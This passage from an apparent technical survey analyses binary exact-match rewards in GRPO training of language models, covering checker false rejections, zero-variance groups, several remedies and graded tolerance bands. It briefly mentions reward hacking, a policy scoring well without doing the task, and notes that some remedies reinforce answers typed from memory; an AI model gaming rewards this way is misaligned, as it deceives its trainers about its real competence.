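Some tasks have several right answers. Two routes may be equally short, and two database queries may return the same rows in different orders. If the environment stores only one of two equally short routes and the policy finds each half the time, the pass probability $p$ is 0.5 even though every answer is correct. The pass probability also falls when a gate requires several values to match. If ten reported numbers must all match, and each matches independently with probability 0.8, then $p = 0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$.

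Theoretical work often sets this problem aside. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, for example, defines a correct answer as one equivalent to the reference for the purposes of the task, so 1/2 and 0.5 would count as equal. But a program has to decide equivalence using rules that don't cover every case.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how many correct answers a rule-based checker rejects. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each of the more than 250,000 mathematics problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified four times, and Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, compared its answers with the reference answers. Prime Verifier is more lenient than an exact string comparison because it recognizes some equivalent LaTeX expressions. It rejected 226,000 responses that had put their answer in the required box. Two language models then judged these responses again, and a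 rejection counted as a mistake only if both accepted the answer.

By this standard, 87,000 of the rejections, or 38.5%, were mistakes. The paper's abstract says that over 38% of model-generated responses were wrongly rejected, but the percentage applies only to rejected responses. If every problem received its four answers, the study covered about a million answers, and roughly 9% of them were wrongly rejected. The researchers checked 200 of the supposed mistakes by hand and agreed that 199 were mistakes. This supports the count but doesn't show how many mistakes the two judges missed.

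The most common cause of mistaken rejections was natural language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. Mistakes also tended to recur on the same problems. If each rejection had independently had a 38.5% chance of being a mistake, about 60% or more of the 95,000 affected problems would have had at least one, but only 42.1% did.

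False rejections harm training more when they cluster. Suppose a policy is right 30% of the time. If the gate rejects 40% of its right answers at random, $p$ drops from 0.30 to 0.18, and the share of zero-variance groups at $G = 8$ rises from 6% to 20%. If the policy instead always writes its answer in a form the gate rejects, $p$ is 0 and every group has zero variance.

Xu and colleagues also looked at groups during training, running GRPO with eight rollouts per problem on 5,000 hard problems, using two 7-billion-parameter models. The language-model judges re-marked the rollouts without affecting the rewards. In one comparison from early training, the checker marked every rollout wrong on 50% of problems, while the judges did so on only 35%. So on about 15% of problems, the checker failed the whole group even though it contained at least one right answer. The gap narrowed later in training.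 It may also be wider than usual, because the researchers chose problems partly by how rarely earlier answers had passed, which favours problems with hard-to-match references.

### How often it happens in training

Several studies report the share of zero-variance groups. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, recorded it for one run on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained six models of five sizes on 500 MATH problems of intermediate difficulty. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analysed the log of a GRPO run on MATH. A student course report tracked a small model on Countdown, a number puzzle, but it relies on single runs and deserves less weight than the others. Bay and Yearick calculated the share for 215,608 Big-Math problems from how often a model had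 solved each one. As a check, they drew small groups from the logged attempts, and the result agreed with their calculation to within two percentage points.

| Source | Task and model | $G$ | Zero-variance groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nie and colleagues | GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 69% of 800 groups |
| Student course report | Countdown, 0.5 billion parameters | 4 | About 22% at the start, about 60% by step 100 |
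| He and colleagues | MATH, Qwen2.5 models, 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | 8 | 28% to 45%, depending on the model |
| *EP-GRPO* | MATH | 8 | 59% of 16,882 steps |
| Bay and Yearick | Big-Math | 8 | 44%, calculated from solve rates |

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He et al.) states in its introduction that 28–45% of "training batches" collapse, but by the paper's own definition the figure is the share of groups within a batch that collapse. It lists 45% for the smallest model and 28% for the largest.

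All five rows concern mathematics or number puzzles, which usually have a well-defined correct answer. None involves a noisy measurement, such as the accuracy of 0.8472, where an exact gate would probably do worse.

The balance between failures and passes differs from run to run. In the run that Nie and colleagues logged, all four rollouts failed in 54.75% of groups and all four passed in 14.5%. Some of the failed answers may have contained correct arithmetic, because training cut answers off at 256 tokens and a long solution could have failed by not reaching its final answer. The untrained model scored 25.5% in the paper's main test but 81.4% in an appendix test, which used 200 questions and sampled answers of up to 512 tokens. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

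Training can raise or lower the rate. As a policy improves, hard tasks move from $p$ near 0 towards the middle, where results within a group vary, and easy tasks move towards $p = 1$, where every attempt passes. In the run analysed in *EP-GRPO*, the rate rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. The student report attributes its increase to easy puzzles that the model had come to solve every time. But in two runs in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* that differed only in random seed, the part of the batch with no gradient grew from 28% to 44% in one and shrank from 56% to 34% in the other.

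It is harder to establish whether these groups explain poor results. Across 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size, He and colleagues found that the rate of zero-variance groups over the first 100 steps accounted for 62% of the variance in final accuracy. Part of that correlation probably reflects the settings, since a stronger model can have fewer all-fail groups and higher accuracy without one causing the other. Learning requires rewards that vary, but more variation isn't always better. When the researchers changed only the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, fewer zero-variance groups no longer meant higher accuracy. At a temperature of 0.9, only 5% of early groups had zero variance and final accuracy was 54%. At 0.3, the figures were 30% and 66%.

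*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked individual prompts with $G = 8$. Hard prompts that improved slowly contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for prompts the model could learn and 5.26 for easy ones. This fits the idea that zero-variance groups hold back hard tasks. However, 35 of the 156 hard prompts (22.4%) contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly, so something else must have held them back.

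### Why the average success rate is misleading

Putting the average success rate into the formula can underestimate the share of zero-variance groups when success rates differ between tasks. If the policy always fails half the tasks and always passes the other half, the average is 0.5, and the formula gives 12.5% zero-variance groups at $G = 4$, but the true share is 100%. If the success probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95 instead, the average is still 0.5 and the true share is 81%.

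Nie and colleagues prove the general result. $D(p, G)$ is a convex function of $p$: its curve is high at both ends and sags in the middle. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, so

$$\mathbb{E}_x[D(p_x, G)] \ge D(\bar{p}, G),$$

where $p_x$ is the success probability on task $x$ and $\bar{p}$ is its average over tasks. For $G = 2$ the gap is exactly twice the variance of $p_x$. The more the tasks differ in difficulty, the more the average understates the problem.

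For Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K at the start of training, the average success rate was 0.325. With $G = 2$, the formula predicts that both attempts at a problem get the same result with probability $0.325^2 + 0.675^2 \approx 0.56$. Nie and colleagues report a measured rate of 0.90, because 57.5% of problems had an estimated $p_x$ of 0 and 22.5% had an estimated $p_x$ of 1.

The 0.90 is probably too high. The published numbers fit exactly if the researchers estimated each $p_x$ from two rollouts. In that case, the remaining 20% of problems had one pass and one failure, so their estimated $p_x$ and predicted zero-variance rate were both 0.5, which gives $0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.5 = 0.90$. But the two rewards differed in those pairs, so only 80% of pairs actually had zero variance. Noise in the estimates makes the tasks look more different than they are, and because the formula is convex, that extra spread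 raises the predicted rate. Even so, 80% is far above 56%. The same researchers found a similar gap at $G = 4$, where an average of about 0.25 predicts 32% and the logged run had 69%.

Two rollouts often can't distinguish a problem with pass rate $p_x = 0$ from one with $p_x = 0.2$, since the latter fails twice in a row 64% of the time. A group of 64 rollouts would almost always contain a pass when $p_x = 0.2$, but no group size produces one when $p_x = 0$.

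## The case for keeping the exact gate and changing the training

Most research on zero-variance groups, in which all rewards are identical, leaves the gate unchanged. On this view, an exact gate specifies what the designer wants, and training wastes these groups because of how it picks tasks or computes advantages. He et al. argue that the checker gives valid feedback on such a group and that GRPO fails to use it.

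*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that later work often uses for comparison, also avoids softer scores because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to score well without doing the task. It gives 1 for an answer equivalent to the reference and −1 for anything else. To make equivalence easy to check, *DAPO* uses a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer is an integer. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new problem asks for $a+b+c$. This removes many of the formatting mismatches that lead a checker to reject correct answers, without loosening the gate.

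Nearly all the evidence for this position comes from mathematics and puzzles, where a near miss is simply wrong.

### Resampling until the batch is full of mixed groups

*DAPO* introduced the best-known sampling remedy, dynamic sampling. One training step works like this:

1. Draw a batch of tasks and sample a group of rollouts for each (512 tasks and 16 rollouts in *DAPO*).
2. Score every rollout with the gate.
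3. Discard the groups in which every rollout passed or every rollout failed, and put the rest in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds less than a full batch, return to step 1. Otherwise, compute advantages and update the policy.

The discarded groups would have contributed nothing, so dropping them does not change the average direction of the update. Replacing them keeps the number of useful groups constant. *DAPO* found that every rollout passes on more and more tasks as training continues, so without replacements the gradient comes from fewer groups and gets noisier. A version that uses less compute drops the uniform groups without replacing them and averages over the rest. If 60% of groups are uniform, this makes the step 2.5 times as large but no less noisy.

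Dynamic sampling requires extra rollouts. With $G = 8$ and $p = 0.01$, it takes about 13 groups, or 104 rollouts, to get one mixed group. In general, when passes are rare, a mixed group takes about $1/p$ rollouts. The algorithm also draws new tasks instead of retrying the old ones, so the buffer fills with tasks of medium difficulty and rarely includes the hardest ones.

In *DAPO*, dynamic sampling was the last of five additions to GRPO and raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, found less benefit when an 8-billion-parameter model started out solving only about 2% of its training problems. Dynamic sampling then had to generate about 50 times as many rollouts as it used:

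| Method | Rollouts | Updates | Average accuracy on six tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 541,000 | 1,056 | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, limited rollouts | 827,000 | 32 | 35.1% |
| Dynamic sampling, same number of updates | 2,859,000 | 1,056 | 49.6% |

Dynamic sampling used more than five times as many rollouts as GRPO but only matched its performance. If the two dynamic-sampling runs started the same way, the first 3% of updates used about 29% of the rollouts. On an easier setup with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, dynamic sampling used 2.45 times as many rollouts as GRPO and gained about 2 points.

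### Larger groups

A larger group is more likely to include both a pass and a failure. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps with ordinary group-mean advantages. Accuracy rose from 25.5% to 28.4% with groups of four, and to 81.7% with groups of eight.

More mixed groups can explain only part of this jump. In the run that Nie and colleagues logged at $G = 4$, about 55% of groups failed throughout, 14% passed throughout and 31% were mixed. If a task's failure probability is $q = 1-p$, a group of eight fails throughout with probability $q^8$, and the average of $q^8$ over tasks is at least the square of the average of $q^4$. With the same policy, at least 30% of groups of eight would still fail throughout, and by the same reasoning at least 2% would pass throughout. The share of mixed groups could therefore rise from 31% to at most 68%, while the gain over the untrained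 model rose from 2.9 points to 56.2.

Learning may reinforce itself here, since every improvement on a hard task makes mixed groups more common. But the runs with groups of eight also differed in other ways. They accumulated gradients over eight passes per update instead of four, and cut answers off at 192 tokens instead of 256.

Extra rollouts can go to only some of the tasks. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) begin each step with a few rollouts per task. They then rank the tasks by reward variance and sample more from the top-ranked ones, repeating both steps until the budget runs out. With a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, their method needed 2.3 times fewer rollouts to reach a target accuracy than GRPO and two other methods. However, a task whose first few rollouts all fail has zero variance and gets no more attempts in that step. If the method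 started with four rollouts per task, this would happen 81% of the time to a task with $p = 0.05$, which is the kind of task that needs a larger group.

### Adding easier tasks

Resampling and larger groups don't help if the policy never passes. Prakash and Buvanesh studied this case with a path-finding puzzle. The prompt lists the connections of a star-shaped graph, with several branches running outwards from a central node. It also names the centre and the tip of one branch, and the model must write out the path between them. The reward uses an exact-equality gate that checks whether the string in the model's answer box matches the true path.

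The difficulty depends on the number of branches and their length. The target task had ten branches of ten nodes each (10×10), and the model being trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved it. Prakash and Buvanesh chose not to fine-tune the model on worked solutions first, because they wanted to know what reinforcement learning could do alone. They ran Dr. GRPO with groups of five, and the model learned nothing. They then tried three methods intended to get more out of sparse rewards, which also failed.

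VinePPO splits a response into steps and runs extra rollouts from each intermediate point to estimate the chance of success from there. It credits each step with the change in that estimate. All the extra rollouts also failed, so every estimate was 0 and no step received credit.

Rewarding Progress does the same but has a different model, the prover, complete the solution. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that could solve the 10×10 task 65% and 85% of the time. These gave nonzero credit about 50% and 60% of the time, but the policy still failed, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the provers were too unlike the policy, so steps that helped a prover did not help the policy.

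**Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning** trains a model to pass at least once in $N$ attempts, which should encourage varied answers. When nearly every attempt fails, it heavily penalizes the failures, and this too made the model repeat characters. A stronger KL penalty kept the text stable, but the success rate stayed at 0.

A faulty implementation is an unlikely explanation, because Dr. GRPO and these three methods all learned a 3×3 version that the model already solved about 20% of the time before training.

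Training on an equal mixture of 10×10 and 5×5 graphs worked, with Dr. GRPO and the gate unchanged. Replacing the 5×5 graphs with other easy graphs did not. With two branches of five nodes in the mixture, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look the answer up in the list of connections without searching. In both cases the average training reward stalled near 0.5, since the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. When the mixture contained all four kinds of graph in equal parts, the model learned all of them, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every difficulty available instead of guessing the right one.

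The prover that solved the 10×10 task 65% of the time had trained only on 5×5 graphs, so training on the easier task was enough to raise $p$ on the hard one from about 0 to 0.65. This suggests that the easier task helped by giving the exact gate plenty of passes and failures to compare on the hard one. The approach requires an easier task that the policy sometimes solves and that teaches a method the harder task needs. A designer can produce such tasks for a graph puzzle by changing two numbers. Prakash and Buvanesh tested one puzzle and one model, and leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or programming.

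### The Sign advantage

Other researchers keep the sampled groups and change the advantage formula. The simplest change is the Sign advantage,

$$A = 2r - 1,$$

which gives +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, whatever the rest of the group did. It is equivalent to a fixed baseline of 0.5, with the result doubled. The four near misses in the opening case would each get −1.

This may seem to conflict with the earlier result that a constant reward cancels out. That result averages over every rollout the policy could produce, whereas an all-fail group contains only failures. Write $s$ for $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$. Splitting the earlier sum into passes and failures gives

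$$p\,\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{pass}] + q\,\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{fail}] = 0.$$

The average over passes is $\nabla p / p$, as shown earlier, so

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{fail}] = -\frac{\nabla p}{q}.$$

The average gradient over failures points in the direction that lowers $p$, so a negative advantage raises $p$. In the ten-string example with $p = 0.1$, $\nabla p$ with respect to the right string's raw score is 0.09, and each failure gives $-0.09/0.9 = -0.1$. Multiplying by −1 raises the right string's score by 0.1. Making one wrong string less likely moves probability to the other nine, including the right one.

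Nie and colleagues use this to prove a theorem about groups. A group fails throughout with probability $q^G$, so all-fail groups contribute an average of

$$q^G \cdot \frac{\nabla p}{q} = q^{G-1}\,\nabla p = \frac{1}{G}\,\nabla\big(1 - q^G\big)$$

to the update. The quantity $1 - q^G$ is called pass@$G$, the chance that at least one of $G$ attempts passes. Penalizing all-fail groups therefore raises pass@$G$ on average. The proof assumes that the rollouts come from the current policy and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

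The extra information comes from the reward scale. A group mean of 0 shows only that the attempts were equal, while a fixed baseline of 0.5 also marks 0 as worse than what the policy could have earned. But if $p = 0$, the policy could not have earned anything else, $\nabla p$ is also 0, and the −1s contribute only noise.

### How much the Sign experiment shows

Nie and colleagues compared Sign with group-mean centring, also dividing by the standard deviation in the latter, in the GSM8K setup described above:

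| Group size | Untrained | Group-mean centring | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 25.5% | 28.4% (7 runs) | 73.8% (7 runs) |
| 8 | 25.5% | 81.7% (7 runs) | 85.8% (5 runs) |

At $G = 4$, the worst Sign run reached 64.6% and the best group-mean run 30.6%, so lucky seeds don't explain the gap. Larger steps alone don't explain it either. Another variant gives every attempt in a uniform group an advantage of $\pm 1/G$. By the researchers' calculation, it takes smaller steps on average than group-mean centring, yet it reached 45.9%.

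The low starting point is a bigger problem. The untrained model may have run out of tokens or written its answers in the wrong form. The evaluation reads the number after four hash signs, so a correct answer without them would probably fail. Nie and colleagues do not say how many failures had these causes, but the untrained model scored 81.4% on their appendix test, which suggests that many did. On that test, one Sign checkpoint scored 93.2% and one group-mean checkpoint 85.3%, a gap of 8 points instead of 45.

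If most failures shared a cause, such as answers running past the token limit, penalizing every failure would discourage that cause on all problems at once. This could explain why Sign did so well, but the experiment has no measurements of format or length to confirm it. If this explanation is right, the model would still have learned something useful from an exact gate, though much of it would not be arithmetic.

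Results elsewhere are mixed. Sign raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 70.4% to 81.7% on GSM8K, but that experiment had no group-mean run for comparison. On MATH-500 with groups of eight, Sign averaged 29.3% over three runs, compared with 32.3% for group-mean centring. The Sign runs scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%, while the group-mean runs all scored between 32% and 33%.

### Virtual rewards and token entropy

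Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO), from He and colleagues, adds made-up rewards to a uniform group before computing the group's mean and standard deviation. These virtual rewards have no rollouts, so they affect the update only through those two statistics. AVSPO adds them when the share of uniform groups in a batch exceeds a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and adapts during training.

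If 55% of the groups in a batch are uniform and $G = 8$, the formula adds six virtual rewards to each uniform group. In an all-fail group, the virtual rewards rise in equal steps from 0.017 to 0.1. The 14 values have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of about 0.034, so each of the eight real failures gets an advantage of −0.73. The maximum of 0.1 is a setting, but changing it to 0.5 would still give −0.73 because the mean and standard deviation scale equally. In an all-pass group, the virtual rewards are below 1, and each real attempt gets an advantage of +0.73.

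AVSPO therefore treats a uniform group as Sign does, with a smaller number in place of 1. In a group of eight, that number ranges from 0.35 with one virtual reward to 0.81 with eight. The virtual rewards add no information about the task or the attempts. He and colleagues acknowledge that these rewards bias the update, but consider this better than stagnation. By the derivation above, the average update on any single task still points along $\nabla p$, so the bias is in how much weight each task gets relative to the others. He and colleagues report accuracy gains of 4 to 6 points over GRPO across model sizes.

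RL-ZVP, the method that Le and colleagues propose, gives different tokens in the same response different advantages. It uses each token's entropy $H_t$, a measure of how uncertain the policy was when it chose that token:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} \alpha H_t & \text{if every rollout passed,} \\ -\alpha\,(\max_k H_k - H_t) & \text{if every rollout failed,} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$. Suppose a response has three tokens with entropies of 0, 1 and 2. If the whole group passed, their advantages are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If the whole group failed, they are −0.2, −0.1 and 0. Le and colleagues reason that high-entropy tokens are often the points where a line of reasoning branches. Successes should therefore reinforce them strongly, and failures should leave them mostly alone so that the policy can try those branches again.

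On six mathematics tests, RL-ZVP beat GRPO by an average of 2.8 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points with an 8-billion-parameter one, using the same number of rollouts. Le and colleagues also tested uniform groups with plain advantages of +1 and −1, which is Sign applied to those groups only. That variant averaged 46.9% on three tests, against 46.8% for GRPO and 49.9% for full RL-ZVP. This result casts doubt on the idea that penalizing uniform failures will usually produce gains like the 45 points in the Sign experiment. It doesn't establish that entropy weighting helps, because removing the weighting also changed the size of the advantages, which matters a lot. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the gain disappeared, and with $\alpha = 0.3$ accuracy fell to 45.8%.

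| Remedy | What happens to an all-fail group | Where the added information comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic sampling | A mixed group, usually on another task, replaces it | Passes on other tasks |
| Larger groups | It gets more attempts | Rare passes on the same task |
| Easier tasks | Nothing, until the policy starts to pass | Passes on tasks that need a similar method |
| Sign | Every attempt gets −1 | The reward scale, on which 0 means failure |
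| AVSPO | Every attempt gets the same negative advantage | The reward scale |
| RL-ZVP | Tokens get penalties, smaller where the policy was less certain | The reward scale and the policy's own uncertainty |

None of these methods uses the distance between a failed result and the reference. If all attempts fail, Sign and AVSPO treat 0.8470 and "banana" alike. RL-ZVP may treat them differently, but only because the policy's entropy was lower when generating one than the other.

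### When passes are very rare

Under Sign, passes and failures each contribute $\nabla p$ to the average gradient. When $p = 0.001$, the failures' contribution is spread over 999 times as many rollouts as the passes', and sampling noise hides it.

Suppose the right string has a probability of 0.001 and nine wrong strings share the rest equally. A failure with an advantage of −1 raises the right string's raw score by 0.001 and lowers the score of the wrong string the policy chose by about 0.89. These larger changes cancel out over many failures, but the remaining noise, measured across all ten scores, only becomes as small as the signal after about 800,000 failures. A pass raises the right string's score by 0.999 and occurs about once in 1,000 rollouts. The number of failures needed grows as $1/p^2$ and the wait for a pass only as $1/p$, so the advantage of waiting for a pass grows as passes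 become rarer.

This fits the weakest result in the Sign experiments, where Qwen3.5-2B scored 17.4% on GSM8K both before and after training. Nie and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to success probabilities near 0 on most problems.

Penalizing failures can also damage the policy. As the failure probability approaches 1, best-of-N-aware fine-tuning with $N = 8$ gives each failure a weight approaching 7, which Prakash and Buvanesh clipped to 3. On an all-fail group it then resembles Sign at triple strength. With the usual weak KL penalty, the policy ended up repeating characters even on 5×5 graphs, a task Dr. GRPO could learn. The derivation shows only that small steps cancel out on average when $p = 0$, so a series of large steps away from the policy's latest outputs can still ruin its text.

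A policy that almost never passes needs information from a source other than the gate's rewards. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the record of each attempt. After a failed rollout, a copy of the policy sees the transcript, the reference answer and, where there is one, a note on the error, and predicts the task's pitfalls. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy trains to make the same predictions from the task description alone. In one experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, 98% of groups failed throughout. Training on the gate's rewards alone ended at 0.0% success, and adding the new objective raised this to 60.6% with the same number of rollouts. The method leaves the gate unchanged, but it needs transcripts that reveal a mistake.

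### When good work fails the gate

The agent that must report 0.8472 may fail the gate without having made a mistake. If the result is an accuracy on 10,000 test examples, a competent rerun matches it exactly about 8% of the time. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the policy's attempts are competent and the others never match. Then the pass rate is $p = 0.08c$ and $\nabla p = 0.08\,\nabla c$, so the gradient still points in the direction that increases $c$, with 8% of the magnitude it would have if every competent attempt passed.

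Larger groups and dynamic sampling can work with that. If half the attempts are competent, 72% of groups of eight have no passing attempt, but only 7% of groups of 64 have none. A typical group of 64 has about 32 competent attempts, of which two or three pass. The other 29 or so get the same negative advantage as the incompetent ones. Once every attempt is competent, passes differ from failures only by luck, and the updates are noise. These remedies also reinforce any attempt that just types 0.8472 from memory.

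Training on easier tasks could help raise $c$. For example, analyses with no random element would teach the agent to find the data and fit the right model, and the exact gate would score them correctly. But a more skilled agent would not raise the 8%. If the result is a 64-bit average error, with a one in 11 trillion chance of a match, resampling would need trillions of rollouts per pass, and the signal in the failures would be weaker than the noise. If the reference is wrong, training can only teach the policy to reproduce the reference's mistake.

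*DAPO* rewrites problems to have integer answers, which suggests another way to keep the equality test. The task could ask for the accuracy to the nearest whole percent, and all four of the agent's attempts would then match the reference of 85. But this gate is in effect a tolerance band, because it accepts every accuracy from 0.845 up to 0.855.

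## The case for accepting results near the reference

Rounding an accuracy to the nearest percent creates a tolerance band indirectly. Other researchers build bands on purpose, because an exact-equality gate fails a measurement or estimate that misses by 0.0002 just as it fails one that misses by 0.5. In *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, Fang, Zha and Di (2025) call exact matching "ill-posed" for predicting how long a delay will last, since several predictions may be close enough to be useful.

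The argument holds only where a closer answer indicates better work. If the answer to a puzzle is 42, the method that produced 41 may be no better than the one that produced 7, and rewarding 41 more than 7 would reinforce a coincidence. But when the task is to rerun an analysis, a small error usually means that most of the work was right.

### Three forms of band

Let $e$ be the absolute difference between a result and the reference, and let $\delta$ be the half-width of the band. A binary band pays

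$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e < \delta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is still an all-or-nothing gate, with a bigger target. A graded band also pays nothing outside, but inside it pays more for smaller errors:

$$R = \max\big(0,\; 1 - (e/\delta)^{\alpha}\big).$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets the shape of the reward curve. With $\alpha = 1$, the reward falls in a straight line from 1 at the reference to 0 at the edge of the band. With $\alpha = 2$, it stays high for small errors and drops faster near the edge. As $\alpha$ grows, $(e/\delta)^\alpha$ goes to 0 for every error inside the band, so the graded band approaches the binary one.

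Robotics suites often use a band that pays in full inside and has a decaying tail outside. ManiSkill's *mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards*, a module for simulated robot tasks, provides a function of this kind named tolerance. By default its tail has the shape of a bell curve and is worth 0.1 at a chosen distance $w$ beyond the edge, which gives

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e \le \delta, \\ 0.1^{\,((e-\delta)/w)^2} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

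In the code, $w$ is named "margin", although it measures the tail and not the band. Setting $w$ to 0 removes the tail, so results inside the band earn 1 and all others earn 0. The function takes a lower and an upper bound, and either can be infinite, which suits a one-sided target such as "at most 30 seconds". If both bounds equal the reference, only an exact result earns 1 and every other result falls in the tail.

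With $\delta = 10$ and $w = 10$, the forms compare as follows:

| Error | Binary band | Graded, $\alpha = 1$ | Graded, $\alpha = 2$ | Band with tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Unlike the other two forms, a graded band can rank rollouts that all fall inside it. The tail is useful when every rollout falls outside the band.

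The four reruns with a target of 0.8472 missed it by 0.0003, 0.0003, 0.0002 and 0.0009. A binary band with $\delta = 0.001$ raises all four rewards from 0 to 1, but because the rewards are still equal, they produce no update. That may be right, since the four attempts were about equally good. A graded band with $\alpha = 1$ gives rewards of 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1, which GRPO turns into advantages of 0.45, 0.45, 0.81 and −1.71. If the attempts differed only in random seed, this full-sized update is based on luck. Grading inside the band is useful when the remaining error still depends on what the policy did.

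### The same policy under four widths

Suppose a policy's results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and their mean is 10 above the reference. Training can help by moving the mean towards the reference. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, a binary band passes a rollout with probability

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta - 10}{10}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\delta - 10}{10}\right).$$

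Moving the mean slightly towards the reference carries some results into the band across its upper edge and pushes others out across its lower edge. The gain in $p$ per unit of movement is the difference between the densities at the two edges,

$$\frac{1}{10}\left[\varphi\!\left(\frac{\delta - 10}{10}\right) - \varphi\!\left(\frac{\delta + 10}{10}\right)\right],$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. For groups of eight, this gives:

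| $\delta$ | Pass rate | Zero-variance groups | Gradient of pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 82% | 0.0024 |
| 5 | 24% | 11% | 0.022 |
| 10 | 48% | 0.8% | 0.034 |
| 30 | 98% | 83% | 0.0054 |

The first row also describes an exact-equality gate in an environment that rounds results to whole numbers. In almost every group, all results fail, and because the two edges of the accepted range are so close together, moving the mean gains barely more passing results than it loses. At $\delta = 30$ the share of zero-variance groups is nearly the same, but in these groups all results pass. The gate rarely rejects a result, even though the policy is still off by 10 on average. The gradient at $\delta = 10$ is about 14 times the gradient at 0.5 and six times the gradient at 30.

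A graded band changes the last row. With $\alpha = 1$, each result inside the band gains $1/\delta$ in reward for every unit it moves towards the reference. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore the share of results in the upper half of the band, minus the share in the lower half, divided by $\delta$:

| $\delta$ | Zero-variance groups, graded band | Gradient of expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
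| 0.5 | 82% | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.021 |
| 30 | Almost none | 0.022 |

Grading doesn't help the narrowest band, because most groups have no result inside it to grade. At $\delta = 30$, it removes the zero-variance groups and makes the gradient four times as large. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps the graded band further, because graded rewards are less spread out than zeros and ones. In a very large group, the gradient divided by the standard deviation is 0.085 for the graded band at $\delta = 30$ and 0.069 for the binary band at $\delta = 10$. In this example, the policy learns slightly faster with a wide graded band than with a well-chosen binary one, and the choice of width matters much less when the band is graded.

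If the mean were 100 away from the reference instead of 10, a result would land in the widest of these bands, within 30 of the reference, only about once in a trillion attempts. Binary and graded bands would therefore both return only zeros. A tail with $w = 30$ would still barely distinguish a result 90 above the reference from one 110 above it, with rewards of 0.0001 and 0.00000008. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would enlarge this difference into a full-sized update. That is useful here because the difference measures progress on the task, whereas it did harm when a length bonus dominated a failed group.

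### Predicting how long a transit delay will last

The most detailed test of bands comes from Fang and colleagues' work on transit alerts in New York. The model reads a short notice, such as one about train delays caused by a signal problem near a station, and predicts how many minutes the disruption will last. The data cover 21,092 events on subways, buses and other services since April 2020. Half lasted 13 minutes or less, but the mean was 42.6 minutes and the longest lasted more than two and a half days.

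The reference durations are themselves estimates, so predictions shouldn't be expected to match them to the minute. The alerts have no field for the end of an event, so a language model read each event's alerts eight times, and a vote across the eight readings determined whether one of the alerts announced that service was back to normal. Events without a clear final alert were excluded.

Fang and colleagues trained language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for 100 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. They compared a graded band, a binary band and a third reward equal to minus the absolute error, which has no band at all. The main comparison used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DAPO and a graded band with $\delta = 30$ minutes and $\alpha = 1$. Replacing the graded band with a binary one cut the share of predictions within five minutes of the reference by 10.6% in relative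 terms, and replacing it with minus the error cut it by 2.9%. Converting their relative changes to absolute values gives:

| Training | Within 5 min | Within 10 min | Within 30 min | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graded band | 43.1% | 63.7% | 80.7% | 38.5 min |
| Minus the error | 41.9% | 61.1% | 79.9% | 39.4 min |
| Binary band | 38.5% | 54.8% | 77.2% | 40.6 min |
| Classical regressor on text features | 34.9% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 30.9 min |

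This run still beat the regressor at five minutes, so "catastrophic", Fang and colleagues' word for the effect of the binary band, is too strong here. But they report that some binary runs lost accuracy towards the end of training and that a few finished below the classical methods, which happened with no other reward.

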